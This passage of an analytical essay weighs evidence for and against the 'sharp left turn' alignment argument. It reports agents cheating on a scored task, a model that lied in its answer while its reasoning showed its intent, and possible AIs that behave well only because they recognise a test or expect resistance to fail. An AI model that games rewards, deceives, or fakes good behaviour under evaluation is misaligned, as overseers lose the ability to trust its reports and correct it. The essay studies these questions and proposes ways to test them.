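The instructions in this study stated the rules plainly, but the agents' score still gave them a reason to cheat, and their earlier training may have too. The 2.4 percent rate shows that they didn't try to cheat every time they could have gained from it, but it doesn't identify the cause. Researchers could learn more by giving an agent the same job many times, with and without a reward for the forbidden shortcut. If it took the shortcut only when doing so raised the score, the reward would probably be the cause. If it broke the rule about as often either way, error would be more likely. To blame a failure to generalize, researchers would also have to show that the same agent followed the rule in situations like its training and broke it in new ones.

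Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that later models may not. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model also revealed its intentions in its reasoning while lying in its answer, so a developer who read only the answers would have missed the deception.

### Can anyone test the claim before the turn?

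Soares expects good results on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, so they do not reassure him. But if a good result is equally likely whether or not a turn is coming, then so is a bad one, and neither result is evidence about the turn. Carlsmith's complaint about one-sided evidence applies here. Anyone who counts emergent misalignment as evidence for the sharp left turn has to count successful repairs as at least slight evidence against it.

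It can be reasonable to learn little from each successful alignment test and much from each failure. Suppose someone puts the chance of a sharp left turn at 30 percent. She thinks a certain test would go well 95 percent of the time if no turn is coming, and 90 percent of the time if one is. A good result lowers her estimate only to 29 percent, while a bad one raises it to 46 percent, because she thinks a bad result is twice as likely if a turn is coming. But she has to choose these numbers before she sees the result, and a long series of successes should still lower her estimate noticeably if each test checks something different.

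Byrnes discounts today's evidence for a different reason. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he defines the turn as the start of open-ended learning by an AI working on its own, and he wrote in January 2025 that this had not yet happened. On his view, results from fine-tuned chatbots and repaired benchmarks therefore aren't evidence of how such a system would behave. A commenter replied that if each new model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, techniques that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes answered that he was not talking about how fast models scale up. The commenter accepted the distinction but would still be surprised if the turn came without any warning in a world of continuous progress.

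Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence, or an AI that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, might change his mind. He did not define the thresholds, so nobody can say whether any of the far more capable AI systems built since then has passed one. Full superintelligence without a turn would certainly convince him, but he notes that this evidence would come too late to be useful.

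Byrnes names no single result that would settle the matter for him, but his definition implies that the relevant evidence is whether a system that judges and builds on its own ideas still behaves well once doing so has given it options its developers never considered. He expects the change to take perhaps a couple of years, so researchers may be able to study weak systems of this kind before strong ones exist.

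A version of Pope's test could use an agent that keeps its memories, tools and methods while it works for weeks in a sealed environment. Researchers would regularly reset a second copy to its starting point and give both copies the same alignment tests at intervals, including situations that only the learning copy's new skills made possible. The results would support the sharp left turn argument if the learning copy's skills grew while its behaviour got worse than the other copy's, and would count against it if the learning copy's behaviour held up through large changes in what it knew and could do. By his own definition, Byrnes could not dismiss the second result as coming from the wrong kind of system.

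The test would share the weakness that Byrnes sees in all testing before release, which is that the AI would go on learning afterwards. A skilled agent might also behave well because it recognised the test. And a sealed environment would be a poor place to detect an AI that cooperates only because it expects resistance to fail, since resistance would fail there.
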